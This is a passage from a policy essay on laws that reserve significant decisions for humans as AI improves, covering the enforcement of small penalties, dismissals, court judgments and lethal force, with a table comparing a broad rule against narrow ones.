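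Enforcing the law tends to reinforce itself, and so does declining to enforce it. An inspector who regards an automated dismissal as a minor lapse might close the file to spare a small employer a ruinous fine. Other employers hear about it and conclude that the practice isn't so bad, and the next inspector is even more reluctant to impose the fine. The first inspector would have imposed a modest fine, and her decision would have been evidence that people disapprove of the practice. Legislators could then have raised the penalty later without losing her cooperation. Kahan's examples include date rape and drunk driving, where reformers wanted the law to condemn conduct that many jurors and officials still excused.

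By this reasoning, SB 947's small penalty may be easier to enforce than a heavy one. California also depends more than most places on officials being willing to enforce the law, because workers cannot sue under the act. Uber's fine showed that heavy penalties do not always deter officials from enforcing a law, but Uber is a multinational company. An official might be more reluctant to impose a heavy penalty on a restaurant owner who let a program choose which of two waiters to keep.

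Better AI would widen the gap that Kahan describes. Inspectors and judges will use AI in their own work, and some will see it make fewer mistakes than their colleagues. Those who do would find it hard to punish an employer whose software made the same decision they would have made.

### One broad rule or several narrow ones

A legislature could reserve every significant decision about a person, or only a few kinds. The table compares a broad rule with three narrow ones.

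| Decisions reserved for humans | Distance from present practice | Best reason if software becomes more accurate | Main threat to public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All significant decisions about people | Large, and probably growing | Institutions continue to need people | Well-known cases where the human made things worse |
| Final judgments in court | Small | The losing party can hold someone to account, and the law can develop | Long delays that software could end |
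| Dismissals | Moderate | A manager has to answer to the worker and can make exceptions | Token review, and rivals that save money by delegating |
| Decisions to use lethal force | Small for nuclear weapons, larger on the battlefield | People can refuse an order, and their involvement slows escalation | Fear that an enemy's machines will act faster |

The broad rule follows most directly from the worry about many small handovers. If people lose influence through thousands of harmless-looking delegations, a law that reserves only the decisions of judges and soldiers for humans will miss most of them. A broad rule also avoids disputes at the edges, such as whether cutting a worker's hours to zero counts as dismissing her. But it would cover decisions that worry people much less than dismissals do, such as who works which shift. Supporters would have to defend the rule where it looks silliest,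 and each example of a human who made a worse decision than the software would count against the whole rule.

A rule that reserves only court judgments for humans would probably keep its support longest. Few courts let software issue final rulings, so almost nobody would have to change what they do, and lawyers would notice a breach. Better software could still weaken the public's objection to automated judges, perhaps first in small claims, where someone who has waited a year for a refund may prefer an immediate ruling from a program.

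Dismissals are harder because many managers already delegate them, so a strict ban might meet the resistance that Acemoglu and Jackson predict. A legislature could begin by making employers tell workers when software chose them for dismissal, then require a conversation before the dismissal takes effect, and only later require a manager to reach her own judgement first. But eight small steps could take a decade, and McAdams's point about entrenched conventions favours acting before automation becomes normal. Gradual tightening therefore suits practices that have already spread, and an immediate rule makes more sense where hardly anyone delegates yet.

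Public support for human control may matter least for lethal force, because people may have no way of knowing whether an army respects it. Acemoglu and Jackson expect reporting to work badly where lawbreakers mostly deal with one another, as duellists did and members of a secretive military unit do. A rule requiring human control would also need an exception for defences against incoming missiles, because there can be no time for a person to decide. Without that exception, commanders would have a good reason to ignore the rule, and might then ignore it when choosing human targets as well.

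A legislature could reserve a few narrowly defined decisions for humans and, following Huq's proposal, require employers and agencies to test the software they use for all other significant decisions. It could also let a rule lapse if the rule exists only because software makes too many mistakes. A requirement for a doctor's approval, for example, could end once independent audits showed that doctors no longer improved the results. Critics would then have little basis for accusing the legislature of protecting doctors' incomes, and more reason to believe it when it said it was keeping a human judge for a reason other than accuracy.
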